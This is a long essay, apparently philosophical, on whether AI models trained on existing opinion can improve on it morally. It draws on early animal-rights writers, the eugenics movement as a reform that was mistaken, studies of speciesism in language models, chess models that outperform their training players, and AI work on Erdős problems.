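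Henry Salt based his argument in *Animals' Rights* (1892) on a premise from the philosopher Herbert Spencer, a widely read defender of individual liberty, who held that every man may do as he wishes provided he doesn't infringe the equal liberty of others. Salt declined to prove that people have rights. He argued that if they do, animals must have them too, because animals also have individuality, character and reason, and he cited Charles Darwin in support. He concluded that animals are entitled to a "restricted freedom" to live a natural life.

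In his chapter titles, Salt called hunting "amateur butchery" and animal experiments "experimental torture", and he gave another chapter to slaughter for food. He complained that other advocates claimed rights for animals and then let any human "want" override them. Yet he himself held that the "permanent needs and interests of the community" could limit these rights, and he allowed killing when it was truly necessary. Gompertz had gone further on this point almost seventy years earlier.

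### An old view with little influence

Some of these ideas were already very old when Primatt published. Salt quotes Porphyry, a philosopher of the Roman Empire who lived about 1,500 years before Primatt and argued that justice towards rational beings requires justice towards "the races below us". Salt also mentions Buddhist and Pythagorean rules against harming innocent animals. In sermons published in 1675, Thomas Hodges told owners they had no right to abuse their beasts, which he called "my Servants and my fellow Servants". CEFAW notes that later writers made many of the same arguments without showing explicit knowledge of his. Morris (1993), reviewing a reprint of Primatt's book, adds that well-known authors such as Alexander Pope and Joseph Addison had already deplored cruelty to animals.

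If a system were trained on the libraries of 1770, its training data would therefore include the claim that people owe animals justice, along with the Golden Rule and descriptions of animal nerves. Far more of the data would take the existing treatment of animals for granted, since that claim had been in print for centuries without persuading many readers.

In 1792 an anonymous author, probably Thomas Taylor, published *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes*, which argued for animal rights to mock Mary Wollstonecraft's book on the rights of women. He meant to show that her reasoning proved too much, since it would give rights to animals as well. A century later, Salt accepted the conclusion that Taylor had found absurd.

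Showing that an argument proves too much works only if the further conclusion it would support is false, and Taylor's readers may have agreed that his was false for bad reasons. The reply to the circularity objection is safer because it relies on rejecting as plainly false the claim that no human reformer ever improved on his culture. But Taylor's parody also shows that a model could learn an argument for animals from a writer who was mocking it.

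### Consistency, observation and felt pain

All four writers seem to have relied mainly on consistency. They took a principle that their readers applied to people and found no good reason not to apply it to other animals. The Pennsylvania Quakers used the same kind of inference from accepted principles against slavery.

The inference also depended on the fact that animals feel. Followers of the French philosopher René Descartes had taught that animals are machines without consciousness, and somebody who believed this could obey the Golden Rule and still whip a horse. In response, the advocates cited anatomy and their own observations.

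Gompertz was the most observant of the four. He assumed that the worst-treated working animals received an average of three blows a minute, or 1,080 in a six-hour working day. He also described a blackbird that came to his window whenever a cat was nearby and led him to the cat. He thought food animals seemed to know their danger, since they fled from people and a sheep would dread a butcher's shop. Elizabeth Anderson used the same kind of evidence against slaveholders when she pointed to the direction in which people escaped.

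But every Londoner could see how the horses were treated. Gompertz thought that people fail to notice things either because they know too little about them or because they are too used to them, and he blamed habit for kind people's indifference to whipping. As in Benjamin Lay's Barbados, most people saw the cruelty every day and did not condemn it. A model can't watch a blackbird, but it can learn from Gompertz's observations and from anatomy textbooks, which contain better evidence about nerves than he had.

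The remaining possible difference between the advocates and language models is sympathy that comes from having felt pain. Primatt wrote that our own sensibility of pain "should teach us to commiserate it in others". Gompertz thought it impossible to explain giddiness or bitterness to anyone who had never felt them. If a model has never felt anything, it may lack something that all four advocates had. This is probably the best support the disanalogy reply can get from their case.

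However, the drivers who flogged the horses had also felt pain. Having felt pain may be necessary for reaching Primatt's conclusion, but it can't explain why he reached it when most of his neighbours didn't. The argument relies on the claim that pain is bad for whoever feels it, which people have written down many times, so a model would not need to discover it. It is less clear whether a model could give animals' pain its proper weight against human convenience.

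Because animals could not testify, their advocates did lack one way of finding their own mistakes. Black abolitionists could tell white campaigners that they did not want their pity, but no animal could correct Bentham when he wrote that a quick death leaves an animal no worse off. Gompertz disagreed with him about killing, and neither could check his view against an animal's testimony.

### How language models compare with people today

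People still disagree about what they owe animals, so we can compare today's models with living people instead of guessing at the opinions of 1930, as researchers must with talkie. But there is no agreed list of correct answers. If a model condemns meat-eating, it departs from what most people accept, but people disagree about whether its view is better.

The most detailed comparison is in *Speciesism in AI*, by Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025). Speciesism means discrimination based on species, by analogy with racism. They first showed 17 models from six groups of developers 1,003 everyday remarks, such as one about loving a new pigskin jacket. They asked each model whether a remark was speciesist and, as a separate task, whether it was morally wrong. On average, the models labelled 86 per cent of the remarks speciesist but only 34 per cent wrong.

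Jotautaitė and colleagues conclude that models recognise speciesism but seldom condemn it. The evidence for recognition is weaker than it looks, because every remark in the set was speciesist by the researchers' definition, and a model that labelled everything speciesist would have scored 100 per cent. This part of the study also has no human comparison for how often models condemn speciesism. Most people would probably see nothing wrong with praising a leather jacket, so a model that objected to a third of such remarks might show much more concern for animals than the public does.

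The models condemned 49 per cent of remarks about fur but 28 per cent of those about meat. They judged the treatment of rabbits wrong 69 per cent of the time and that of sheep 27 per cent. Jotautaitė and colleagues point out that this broadly matches custom in the West, where people have turned against fur but still accept meat. A difference in capacity to suffer can hardly explain so large a gap between rabbits and sheep.

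Researchers later tested for the same bias in what models write by asking four models to continue phrases about killing, processing or eating an animal. The models objected about 95 per cent of the time when the animal was a cat, dog or dolphin, but about 59 per cent of the continuations about pigs, cows or chickens were approving or raised no objection. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the exception, objecting to 71 per cent of the prompts about farmed animals. The models also justified violence in 19 per cent of the farmed-animal texts and in fewer than 1 per cent of the others. Most of the models drew a line between dogs and pigs, as most English speakers do, but Bentham's question about suffering gives no support for protecting only the dogs.

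Jotautaitė and colleagues also gave seven models three questionnaires that psychologists had already used with people. One measures agreement with statements such as "Humans have the right to use animals however they want to" on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher scores mean more speciesism. A sample of 1,122 Americans had averaged about 3.6. The models' scores ran from 1.8 for DeepSeek-R1 to 3.3 for Llama 4 Maverick, and all except Llama were considerably below the human average. The models therefore departed from majority opinion, at least in words. But agreeing with a general statement in favour of animals requires little commitment. The human average was itself slightly on the animals' side of the scale's midpoint, in a country where most people eat meat.

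In the second questionnaire, two boats are sinking and only one can be saved. The models nearly always chose to save one human rather than dogs or pigs, even a hundred of them. They favoured humans more strongly than American adults did, and far more than children aged five to nine, so here they departed from majority opinion in the opposite direction.

In the third questionnaire, medicine can save only one of two patients. Respondents are told how intelligent each patient is, and that both have the same capacity to suffer. Human participants preferred to save a human over a chimpanzee, regardless of the patients' intelligence. When the two were equally intelligent, none of the seven models had a preference. When the chimpanzee was more intelligent, five models chose the chimpanzee and two had no preference.

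This is the clearest disagreement between the models and the public, but it isn't obviously a step towards Primatt's or Bentham's views. Both men denied that lesser mental powers justify cruelty, while the models gave intelligence so much weight that they also preferred the more intelligent of two humans, more strongly than people did. Bentham might have allowed intelligence to count in a choice about who lives, since he thought it mattered whether a creature can look ahead to its own death. Jotautaitė and colleagues are also cautious because the question draws attention to intelligence, and they don't know whether the models would have given as much weight to an irrelevant trait if it had been mentioned instead.

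All of these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them. Newer tests mostly measure different things. In 2025 Arturs Kaņepājs and colleagues presented AnimalHarmBench, which measured the risk that a model's answers would lead to animals being harmed. Its successor, ANIMA, tests how well a model reasons about animal welfare, with 26 questions across 13 ethical dimensions. In *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?*, Luong, Chen and colleagues (2026) put animal welfare issues into everyday requests without pointing them out, then argued against the model's answer for three rounds.

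These tests respond to a weakness in questionnaires. Faunalytics' *CompassionBench* observes that almost any AI says it cares about animals when asked, because that is the expected answer. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) adds that even the newer question-and-answer tests don't measure what a model does when it has tools and can act. The people who wrote ANIMA decided what counts as good reasoning about animals, so a good score can show that a model agrees with them, but doesn't by itself show how the model compares with the public.

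### Where the models' departures could come from

When a model shows more concern for animals than the public does, the simplest explanation is that it learned the view from a minority of its sources. Today's models were very probably trained on Bentham, Salt, and decades of later philosophy about animals. The questionnaire results may have an even simpler explanation. Jotautaitė and colleagues assume that the models' training data included the surveys, so a model might have learned which answers sound ethical.

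Most of the training text supports the opposite view. *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022) found that training data for language models reflected a habit of denying that animals have minds. This could explain why the models accept meat and leather more readily than their answers to general statements would suggest.

Developers' choices probably matter too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called 30 per cent of the speciesist remarks wrong, while its successors, Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, called 19 and 21 per cent wrong. Across three successive Gemini models, the share fell by about six percentage points with each version. Llama 3.3 called 53 per cent wrong, more than either an older, larger Llama model or the newer Llama 4. What people have written about animals can't have changed much between these releases, so the differences more likely came from how companies selected text and trained their models. Developers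 may not have had animals in mind, since training a model to please its raters could accidentally shift its answers about meat. Jotautaitė and colleagues suspect that both the training text and the later training contribute, but say they cannot separate the two.

An experiment could separate them by training one copy of a model on extra documents about animals and leaving another copy alone. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) studies this kind of training. It used ANIMA to measure concern for animals, and separate tests to measure compassion towards people and power-seeking. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) examines how the wording of a text affects a model's reasoning about animals. Its test gives a model two answers, one that sides with the animals and one that acknowledges the concern but reaches a different conclusion. The two answers use similar vocabulary because a model could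 otherwise seem sympathetic merely because it was trained on a lot of text about animal welfare.

Whichever explanation is right, these results give little evidence that a model worked out a better view for itself. Choosing a minority view for good reasons would still count in a model's favour, as it did for Thomas Clarkson when he sided with Anthony Benezet. But the models don't apply any one reason very consistently. Someone persuaded by Bentham would treat pigs and dogs alike, and someone persuaded by Gompertz would object to the leather jacket. The models had access to these arguments but mostly kept to custom where custom is strongest. This pattern fits the unreliability version of the objection better than the impossibility version, and it would describe most people equally well.

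Sentient Futures, which revised AnimalHarmBench, argues that other kinds of feedback are especially unlikely to correct a model's blind spots about animals. If a model insults a group of people, a user from that group can complain, and a rater can mark the answer down. Animals can't do either, so any correction has to come from people who have already taken their side.

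## Eugenicists: reformers who broke with their culture and were wrong

People cite the abolitionists and the early advocates for animals because many now share their views. Writers on moral progress usually begin with examples their readers already accept. Albersmeier (2022) points out in *The Concept of Moral Progress* that the most common example is the abolition of slavery in Britain and the United States. Starting with such examples is reasonable when defining progress, but it is a poor way to find out how often people who reject the opinions of their time are right, because it leaves out those who rejected them and were wrong.

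The eugenicists are the best-known people it leaves out. Eugenics was a movement to improve the human population by influencing who had children. It began largely as one English scientist's proposal, gained the support of professors, philanthropists and judges, and led American states to forcibly sterilise tens of thousands of people.

### From Galton's lectures to the sterilisation laws

Francis Galton, a pioneer of statistics, coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. In a 1901 lecture included in *Essays in Eugenics* (Galton, 1909), he argued that "civic worth", meaning the character, ability and energy of a useful citizen, varies much as height does, with most people near the average and a few at either extreme. He matched his grades of worth to Charles Booth's classes of Londoners, which were based mostly on earnings. Criminals and casual labourers fell into the lowest grades, which Galton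 called "undesirables". He believed that children inherit much of their worth, and that a nation would therefore improve if its more useful classes had more than their share of the children.

Galton presented eugenics as a moral cause as well as a science. "What Nature does blindly, slowly, and ruthlessly, man may do providently, quickly, and kindly," he wrote. He argued that because people had this power, they had a duty to use it, just as they had a duty to help neighbours in misfortune. He said eugenics would extend philanthropy to future generations and forbid "sentimental charity" that harmed the race. He hoped it would enter the national conscience "like a new religion", though he warned that hasty action would discredit it.

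Galton mostly wanted to encourage the right marriages, but he thought some people were "unquestionably unfit" to have children. American legislatures chose to sterilise such people. On 9 March 1907 the governor of Indiana signed the first state eugenics law. It made sterilisation mandatory for certain criminals, rapists, "idiots" and "imbeciles" in state custody, according to the Indiana Historical Bureau's *1907 Indiana Eugenics Law* (2007). The law, the *Indiana Sterilization Statute* (1907), passed the House by 59 votes to 22 and the Senate by 28 to 16. Harry Sharp, a doctor at the state reformatory, had begun sterilising inmates before the law existed, and claimed to have sterilised about 500 between 1899 and 1909.

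A new governor stopped the operations in 1909, and Indiana's Supreme Court struck the law down in 1921. The legislature passed another in 1927 and extended it in 1931. Of the 141 people the state sterilised over the next three years, 88 were fifteen or younger. Indiana had sterilised about 2,500 people before it repealed the laws in 1974.

In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the United States Supreme Court upheld Virginia's order to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman in the State Colony for Epileptics and Feeble Minded. Officials had classed her, her mother and her small daughter as feeble-minded. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in the ruling, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough," and surgeons then sterilised Buck.

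Teaching American History's *Buck v. Bell* reports that almost 70,000 people were sterilised in the United States, about 20,000 of them in California, and that North Carolina's programme lasted until 1977. The Greenfield Reporter, an Indiana newspaper, estimates the national total at 65,000. According to *Centering disability visibility in reproductive health care*, the Supreme Court has never overturned its 1927 decision in *Buck v. Bell*.

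### Extending accepted premises

The Pennsylvania Quakers took a principle their neighbours already accepted and applied it where their neighbours did not. Holmes's opinion has the same form:

1. The state may call on its best citizens to give their lives for the public welfare.
2. It may therefore ask for a smaller sacrifice from people who "sap the strength of the State".
3. The state may also compel people to accept vaccination, for the public good.
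4. Sterilisation is a smaller sacrifice than death, and it protects the public as vaccination does.
5. So the state may compel sterilisation.

A careful reader in 1927 could have found gaps in this argument. Vaccination protects the person who receives it, while sterilisation was supposed to benefit mainly other people. Holmes also said, without citing evidence, that those concerned often did not feel the operation was a sacrifice. *Victims of eugenic sterilisation in Utah* describes a teenage boy at a state school who objected violently when he learned he was due for the operation, because he wanted children.

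But the Golden Rule argument against slavery had a gap too, which the Germantown Quakers closed by making an exception for evildoers. The more important difference was in the premises, because an inference carries over any errors they contain. The eugenicists relied on a belief shared by many educated people, that poverty and crime were hereditary. They rejected common views about marriage and charity but still held the common low opinion of the poor.

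In the preface to his essays, Galton observed that people absorb public opinion so thoroughly that its dictates "seem to be original and individual" to them. He doesn't seem to have suspected that his own ranking of Londoners by their wages might also reflect public opinion.

A system trained on the books and newspapers of 1900 would have had all of Holmes's materials: compulsory vaccination, sacrifice in war, and Galton's tables of heredity. By 1930, the training data would also have included his conclusion in favour of sterilisation, with the Supreme Court's approval. If such a system could reason from the Golden Rule to abolition, as the Quakers did, it could also have reasoned from vaccination to sterilisation, as Holmes did. So a model, like a person, can depart from its culture without improving on it.

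### The people who objected

Galton reports a common objection to eugenics, that people would never tolerate interference with their freedom to marry. He answered with a survey of marriage customs, including bans on polygamy, rules against marrying outside one's caste, and the biblical law that a man must marry his brother's widow if she had no son. These customs are good evidence that societies can restrict marriage, but they don't show that societies should.

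Other critics said that nobody could agree on which qualities to breed for. Galton (1905) took this objection more seriously. In *Eugenics Its Definition, Scope and Aims*, he imagined a wise sparrow that goes from cage to cage collecting the animals' opinions to build a system of absolute morality. It finds that predators and prey have opposite ideals, and that most fish think nothing of maternal affection. Galton replied that everyone at least values health and vigour, and that this was enough to begin with. But agreement on those values could not justify the Indiana law, which covered criminals regardless of their health.

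*The Sterilisation of the Unfit* (1913), an article in a medical journal, objected that compulsory sterilisation would take away "the natural right to reproduce one's kind" and compared the policy to the Spartan custom of leaving deformed babies in the wilderness to die. The article accepted the medical opinion that insanity and feeble-mindedness were hereditary, so its author could see something wrong with the eugenicists' proposal without better science than they had.

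In Indiana, Governor Thomas Marshall doubted that the 1907 law was constitutional. According to the University of Vermont, he stopped the operations by threatening the funding of institutions that performed them. The state's Supreme Court objected that the law denied inmates due process, and in 1927 the legislature met that objection by letting them appeal to the courts.

Carrie Buck's side argued that no circumstances could justify such an order, and that the Virginia law was unequal because it applied only to people in institutions. Holmes dismissed the equality argument as "the usual last resort of constitutional arguments". The Court sided with him eight to one. Pierce Butler dissented, but Berns (1953) notes that he did not give his reasons. Wikipedia's article *Buck v. Bell* mentions that Butler was a devout Catholic, which may have influenced his dissent.

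Most of these objectors were defending something old, such as the freedom to marry or the right to have children. To support abolition and oppose sterilisation, a person would have had to side with the reformers on the first and with custom on the second.

### A filter for moral proposals

Good departures from common opinion can be hard to pick out, as an invented example shows. Suppose people depart from common opinion in 1,000 ways, of which 50 are improvements and 950 are errors. A filter, such as a panel of judges or a set of tests, accepts 80 per cent of the improvements and 20 per cent of the errors. That is 40 improvements and 190 errors, so only about 17 per cent of the 230 accepted departures are improvements.

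The filter classifies both improvements and errors correctly four times out of five, but there are nineteen times as many errors. For 90 per cent of what it accepts to be improvements, it can accept only four or five errors alongside the 40 improvements, or about 0.5 per cent of the 950 errors.

These figures support the recognition version of the circularity objection, which is that nobody could tell a system's improvements from its errors. Even if a model produced 50 real improvements, its users would have little reason to trust any particular one. Mathematicians can reject nearly every bad proof because a program can check each step, but there is no such program for ethics.

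The example's support depends on the assumption that 50 of the 1,000 departures were improvements, and nobody knows the real number. If 500 were, the same filter would pass 400 improvements and 100 errors, so 80 per cent of what passed would be right. I don't expect the true share of improvements to be nearly that high, since there are usually more ways to make a practice worse than better, but this is a guess.

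People can also apply more than one filter. If a departure had to pass four filters of the same quality that made their mistakes independently, about 20 of the 50 improvements would pass, along with one or two errors. About 93 per cent of the departures that passed would be improvements, but the filters would reject about 30 other improvements.

Independence is the difficult condition to meet. A legislature, the Supreme Court and many experts approved of eugenics. *Can Psychiatry be Misused Again?* states that American academics widely accepted it before the First World War. *To the Rescue* (1915), a notice in a medical journal, described a wealthy widow's plan to fund the promotion of eugenics as a "work of love" and listed the scientists who would supervise it, with Alexander Graham Bell as chairman. These people had all heard the same claims about heredity, so they didn't check eugenics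 independently. Adding more of them to the panel would not have removed their shared error.

Even so, "nobody could tell" is too strong. In the example, a departure that passes one filter is more than three times as likely to be right as one that hasn't been through any. A one-in-six chance of being right is enough to make a view worth investigating, but too low to justify operating on anyone.

The calculation is also the same whoever proposes the departures. A Londoner who read Ottobah Cugoano in 1787 and an Indiana legislator who heard Sharp's case in 1907 each had to judge an unpopular proposal without knowing how later generations would see it. So one can again reply that the objection proves too much, because if the difficulty of recognising improvements discredits moral insight from models, it also discredits the abolitionists' insight.

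The reply is weaker here than it was against the impossibility version, because people in 1787 or 1907 may have been bad at telling good reforms from bad ones. People can sometimes tell, since most now accept abolition and reject forced sterilisation, but reaching those views took decades. A model that can produce a thousand moral proposals in an afternoon would leave people much less time for each.

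### Whether hindsight can be trusted

All of this assumes that people today are right about abolition and eugenics. They judge the past by present standards, which are bound to make the present look good. *Moral Teleology* (2023), by the philosopher Hanno Sauer, discusses this worry under the heading "Circularity and Smugness". This circularity differs from the one in the objection about AI because it concerns how people assess moral change, not where they get their moral opinions.

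Sauer rejects the worry for two reasons. First, scientists also judge earlier science by their current criteria, since they have no others. Second, later moral standards grew out of earlier ones through experience. They did not change for no reason, as if a society of chess players had woken up one morning playing poker. In Sauer's version, some of the chess players protest and ask for rules more like poker's. The society tries a few, more people do well under them, and the neighbours begin to copy them.

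The comparison with science seems fair, but the story about chess fits eugenics uncomfortably well. Eugenics also grew out of earlier moral concerns, for the poor and for future generations. Reformers campaigned for it, legislatures tried it, and other states copied Indiana. If it had lasted, its supporters could have told the same story about learning from experience.

Sauer makes a further point that does separate the two cases. He observes that people gave up a religious account of nature because it failed by its own standards, and eugenics failed in the same way. Its advocates promised kindness and sound science but delivered forced surgery on children and a mistaken theory of poverty. A critic can therefore condemn them by the standards they professed without relying on modern ones.

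The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, describes a more sceptical possibility. He imagines a culture's values as 26 numbers, each between −1 and +1, measuring things such as how much it values racial equality. On what he calls the Random Walk Theory, the numbers drift without any overall direction, and every generation approves of its own values. On the Arc of History Theory, the numbers tend slowly towards the best values, with some setbacks.

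Schwitzgebel suggests testing the two theories by surveying many cultures over centuries. If the Arc of History Theory is right, there should be lasting trends, and some values should be hard for a society to abandon once it has adopted them. He does not say which theory is true. We can't tell from the history of eugenics which is true, because a view that rises and falls within a century could be either a setback or part of the drift. Even a clear trend would leave doubt, since societies might converge on values that are merely convenient for them.

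If the Random Walk Theory is right, the abolitionists differ from the eugenicists only in that later opinion happened to move toward their views. The proves-too-much reply would then lose a premise it needs, that some reformers really improved on their cultures. But the theory would not support the view that humans have a source of insight that models lack, because it implies that humans make no moral progress either.

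In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, Evan Williams (2015) believes in objective moral truth but still distrusts present-day moral views. His first argument is inductive. Almost every past society committed serious wrongs without recognising them, including the Romans, who were proud of having abolished human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. We are in much the same position, so we probably have blind spots as bad as theirs.

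His second argument is about probability. Suppose someone is 95 per cent confident that each of 15 practices, such as eating meat or imprisoning so many people, is not a moral catastrophe. If the 15 questions are independent, the chance that none of the practices is a catastrophe is 0.95 to the 15th power, or about 46 per cent, so more likely than not at least one is. The exact figure depends on both assumptions, but Williams thinks a full list would be longer, which would make the chance of no catastrophe even lower.

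If he is right, the people who judge a model's moral claims today have serious blind spots. They would be especially likely to reject a claim that corrected one of their worst mistakes, and to accept one that repeated it.

Williams wants society to treat intellectual progress as urgent, so that it can find its mistakes sooner. He lists measures to consider if they would help, such as concentrating education on the most talented children and focusing medicine on keeping people productive rather than on easing the suffering of the old and dying. Galton similarly reasoned that the weaker members of society should give something up for later generations. Williams admits that such measures might later need to be reversed.

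### What people could have noticed at the time

The abolitionists and the eugenicists both appealed to compassion and thought they were ahead of their time, so neither of these obvious signs would have told them apart. Judging them by expert approval would have favoured the eugenicists.

The quality of reformers' evidence is a better sign of whether they were right. Thomas Clarkson got evidence from slave traders who had no wish to end the trade. *Tribe of Ishmael*, an 1881 study that influenced Indiana's officials, was by a preacher, Oscar McCulloch, who claimed to have traced poverty and vice through generations of Indianapolis families. McCulloch wrote that one man, Robert Ross, had seduced all his daughters. A local charity recorded that Ross was "very industrious" and sober, and his employer and minister agreed. The Indiana Historical Bureau cites an archivist, Robert Horton, who concluded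 that McCulloch saw what he wanted to see.

Galton's own statistics should also have made his readers more cautious. He had found that the children of exceptional parents tend to be closer to the average than their parents are. Facing History & Ourselves' *The Origins of Eugenics* argues that, if this held for people, it would make improving the race impossible. That goes too far, because in Galton's table of inheritance the best parents still have better children than most. But the same table undermines the case for sterilisation. In its imaginary population of 10,000 couples, only 6 of the 34 sons in the lowest grade have parents in that grade. The other 28 would still have been born if everyone in the lowest grade had been sterilised.

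Another sign is who would bear the burden of the reform. Quaker abolitionists asked members of their own society to give up property, whereas the eugenicists asked other people to give up having children, and seldom sought the victims' testimony that might have corrected them. Burdening other people is a reason for suspicion but not a reliable test, because compulsory schooling also burdened poor families who had not asked for it, and most people now think it was an improvement.

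Reversibility is perhaps the most useful sign, because people can check for it without knowing whether a reform is right. Indiana repealed its laws in 1974 but could not undo the sterilisations. Galton recognised that predictions about a person's children might be wrong. He compared the problem to the legal maxim that it is better to let many guilty people go than to punish one innocent person, but he thought it "dangerous to yield far" to that maxim. A reader who knew nothing about heredity could have noticed that he was asking for less protection against mistakes that would be permanent.

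These signs are easier to choose now that we know which movement was right. With only two movements to compare and many features to choose from, we were bound to find some that separate them. To test the signs, someone would have to fix the list first and then apply it to many other reform movements, including forgotten ones, without knowing how each had turned out.

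## Machines that outperform the human examples they learned from

The circularity objection rests on the general premise that whatever learns only from a body of opinion cannot improve on it. This premise is hard to test in ethics, because people disagree about which changes are improvements. In chess the better player wins more games, so researchers can measure whether a machine plays better than the people it learned from.

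### Chess models that beat their teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on written records of chess games from Lichess. The models learned to predict the next character in a record, much as a chatbot learns to predict the next word. The researchers gave them no view of the board, no rules and no information about how good the players were.

Lichess gives every player a rating, which rises with wins and falls with losses. One model learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, a second from players up to 1300, and a third from players up to 1500. Each played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three different strengths. The first two models reached a rating of about 1500. A player rated 1500 would normally take about 95 per cent of the points against one rated 1000, so the first model was far stronger than the players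 it learned from. The third model did no better than the best players it learned from.

The improvement depended on temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choices are. Shannon Vallor discussed what happens when developers raise it, but Zhang and colleagues lowered it. If a model gives one move a probability of 40 per cent and two others 30 per cent each, it plays the first move 40 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.1 that rises to about 90 per cent, and at 0.001, the lowest setting in the study, it plays the first move practically always.

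At a temperature of 1, a model that has learned perfectly can't outperform the best player it learned from. If there are *k* players and *f*ᵢ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that player *i* makes move *y* in position *x*, the model learns the average, (1/*k*) Σ *f*ᵢ(*y* | *x*). The expected quality of its moves is then the average of the players' expected qualities, which can't exceed the highest of them. At a very low temperature, the model instead plays the move the players would most often choose, as if they had voted. Weak players often choose good moves and then lose the game with a blunder. If they blunder in different ways, each blunder gets few votes.

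Most of the gain from lowering the temperature came from a few positions. The model's estimated chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions.

The vote works only if the players make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who does. They support this by finding less variety in the moves from the collection of games by players rated up to 1500. They could measure variety only in positions that occurred in many games, so the explanation is tentative.

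These results refute the idea that an imitator can't outperform the best individual it imitates. They weaken the objection less if "existing opinion" means the majority view, because a model that plays the most popular move is returning the majority view. The model has to infer that move from similar positions, since most positions after the opening occur in only one game. Benjamin Lay's moral views improved on those around him in Philadelphia, but he didn't reach them by finding out what most Quakers thought. Zhang and colleagues also caution that removing errors in this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

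### When a majority vote makes things worse

Arithmetic shows why voting helps with some errors and not others. Suppose several judges answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a probability of 0.6 of being right. The probability that all of three judges are right is 0.6³ = 0.216, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so a majority of three is right about 65 per cent of the time. A majority of 25, which needs at least 13 correct answers, is right about 85 per cent of the time. If each judge has only a 0.4 chance of being right, a majority of three is right about 35 per cent of the time, and a majority of 25 about 15 per cent.

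| Number of judges | Majority right if each judge is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each judge is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Voting therefore removes scattered errors but reinforces shared ones. Acceptance of slavery was a shared error in Philadelphia in 1700, so polling more colonists would have made the wrong answer more certain.

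A good overall score can hide poor performance on the questions that most people get wrong. Imagine 100 moral questions, with each judge 60 per cent likely to be right on 90 of them and 40 per cent likely on the other ten. A single judge gets 58 right on average, and the majority of 25 judges gets about 78. But on the ten harder questions, a single judge averages four right answers and the majority only about one and a half. A model that learned to give the majority's answer would score higher overall than any of its sources, but lower than most of them on the questions where reform was needed.

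Real judges aren't independent either. Quakers learned their opinions from one another, so a hundred of them would have been worth fewer than a hundred independent votes, even on questions that most of them got right.

### Choosing between sources and combining them

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish voting from two other ways to outperform a group of teachers. To study them, they invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, simulated experts who each knew some of the facts, and trained language models on what these experts wrote.

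They call the voting effect skill denoising. When each of 100 experts knew only 20 per cent of the facts and made random mistakes about the rest, the model still answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly. This was possible because a question such as "Where was this person born?" has many possible wrong answers. If the mistakes scatter among them, the right answer can be the most common one even though most people miss it. Mistakes don't scatter this way in the table above, where judges who are usually wrong make a majority that is almost always wrong. The question of whether a Quaker could own slaves also had few possible answers, and most people gave the same wrong one.

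In what they call skill selection, the model learns to follow different experts on different subjects. Abreu and colleagues introduce this because non-experts often share misconceptions, and voting can't remove those. Their models became almost perfectly accurate even when each expert knew only 1 per cent of the facts, provided that there were enough experts and that they wrote mostly about what they knew. For two experts, *a* and *b*, the model can outperform both only if

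E[(*r*ₐ − *r*_b)(*g*ₐ − *g*_b)] > 0,

where *r* is how well an expert answers a question and *g* is the share of the writing on it that comes from that expert. On average, whoever knows more about a question has to write more about it.

Published writing on slavery fell far short of this condition, because slaves knew the most about slavery but published far less than planters and politicians did. Thomas Clarkson got around this by considering what each author had to gain, but the experiment doesn't test whether a model can do that.

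The last kind, skill generalisation, is the closest to what the Quaker abolitionists did. Suppose one expert knows who founded a town and another knows where that person was born. Neither alone can say where the town's founder was born, but a model that learned from both might. Abreu and colleagues found that a model answered 34 per cent of such questions correctly, compared with 20 per cent for a simple guessing strategy. The model's score rose to more than 60 per cent when it could write out the intermediate step. The Quakers' argument about stolen goods similarly combined a moral rule with reports of how slavers got their captives.

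The model's training included up to 80,000 examples of facts combined in this way, so it had seen the kind of step it needed to take, though not the particular ones in the test. The Quakers had also seen arguments from scripture before. But Abreu and colleagues don't claim to cover what they call skill discovery. The best evidence on whether models can find something nobody knew comes from mathematics.

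### Problems that no human had solved

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and more than half of those in Thomas Bloom's online catalogue are still unsolved. In 2026 Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, picked 68 unsolved conjectures from it for their interest and difficulty. Epoch AI, an organisation that measures progress in AI, then tested five models on them. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports each model's results after one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, settled none.

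Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with Astra, often on larger budgets. Across all of Epoch AI's attempts, which cost more than $220,000 in total, Astra settled five of the conjectures. One of them, from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest of *n* such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that, however small a fraction one chooses, some set has a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, explain that Astra first did this during the official test, but they didn't count it towards the score because the solution cost $405 at the model's actual prices.

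Nobody knew a solution to any of the 68 conjectures in August 2026, so Astra can't have copied one. Its solutions may still consist largely of known ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small change to an existing method can solve even a famous problem, and that experts need time to judge how much of a solution is new. But the Quakers' arguments also combined ideas their readers already had. A new conclusion drawn from old ideas is enough to refute the claim that a system can only return what went into it.

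Mathematics is a less exact test of the general premise than chess, though, because a model that does mathematics may have learned from more than human examples. Developers can let a model attempt a problem many times and reward it whenever a program confirms its answer. The model then gets information about which answers are right that doesn't come from anyone's opinion.

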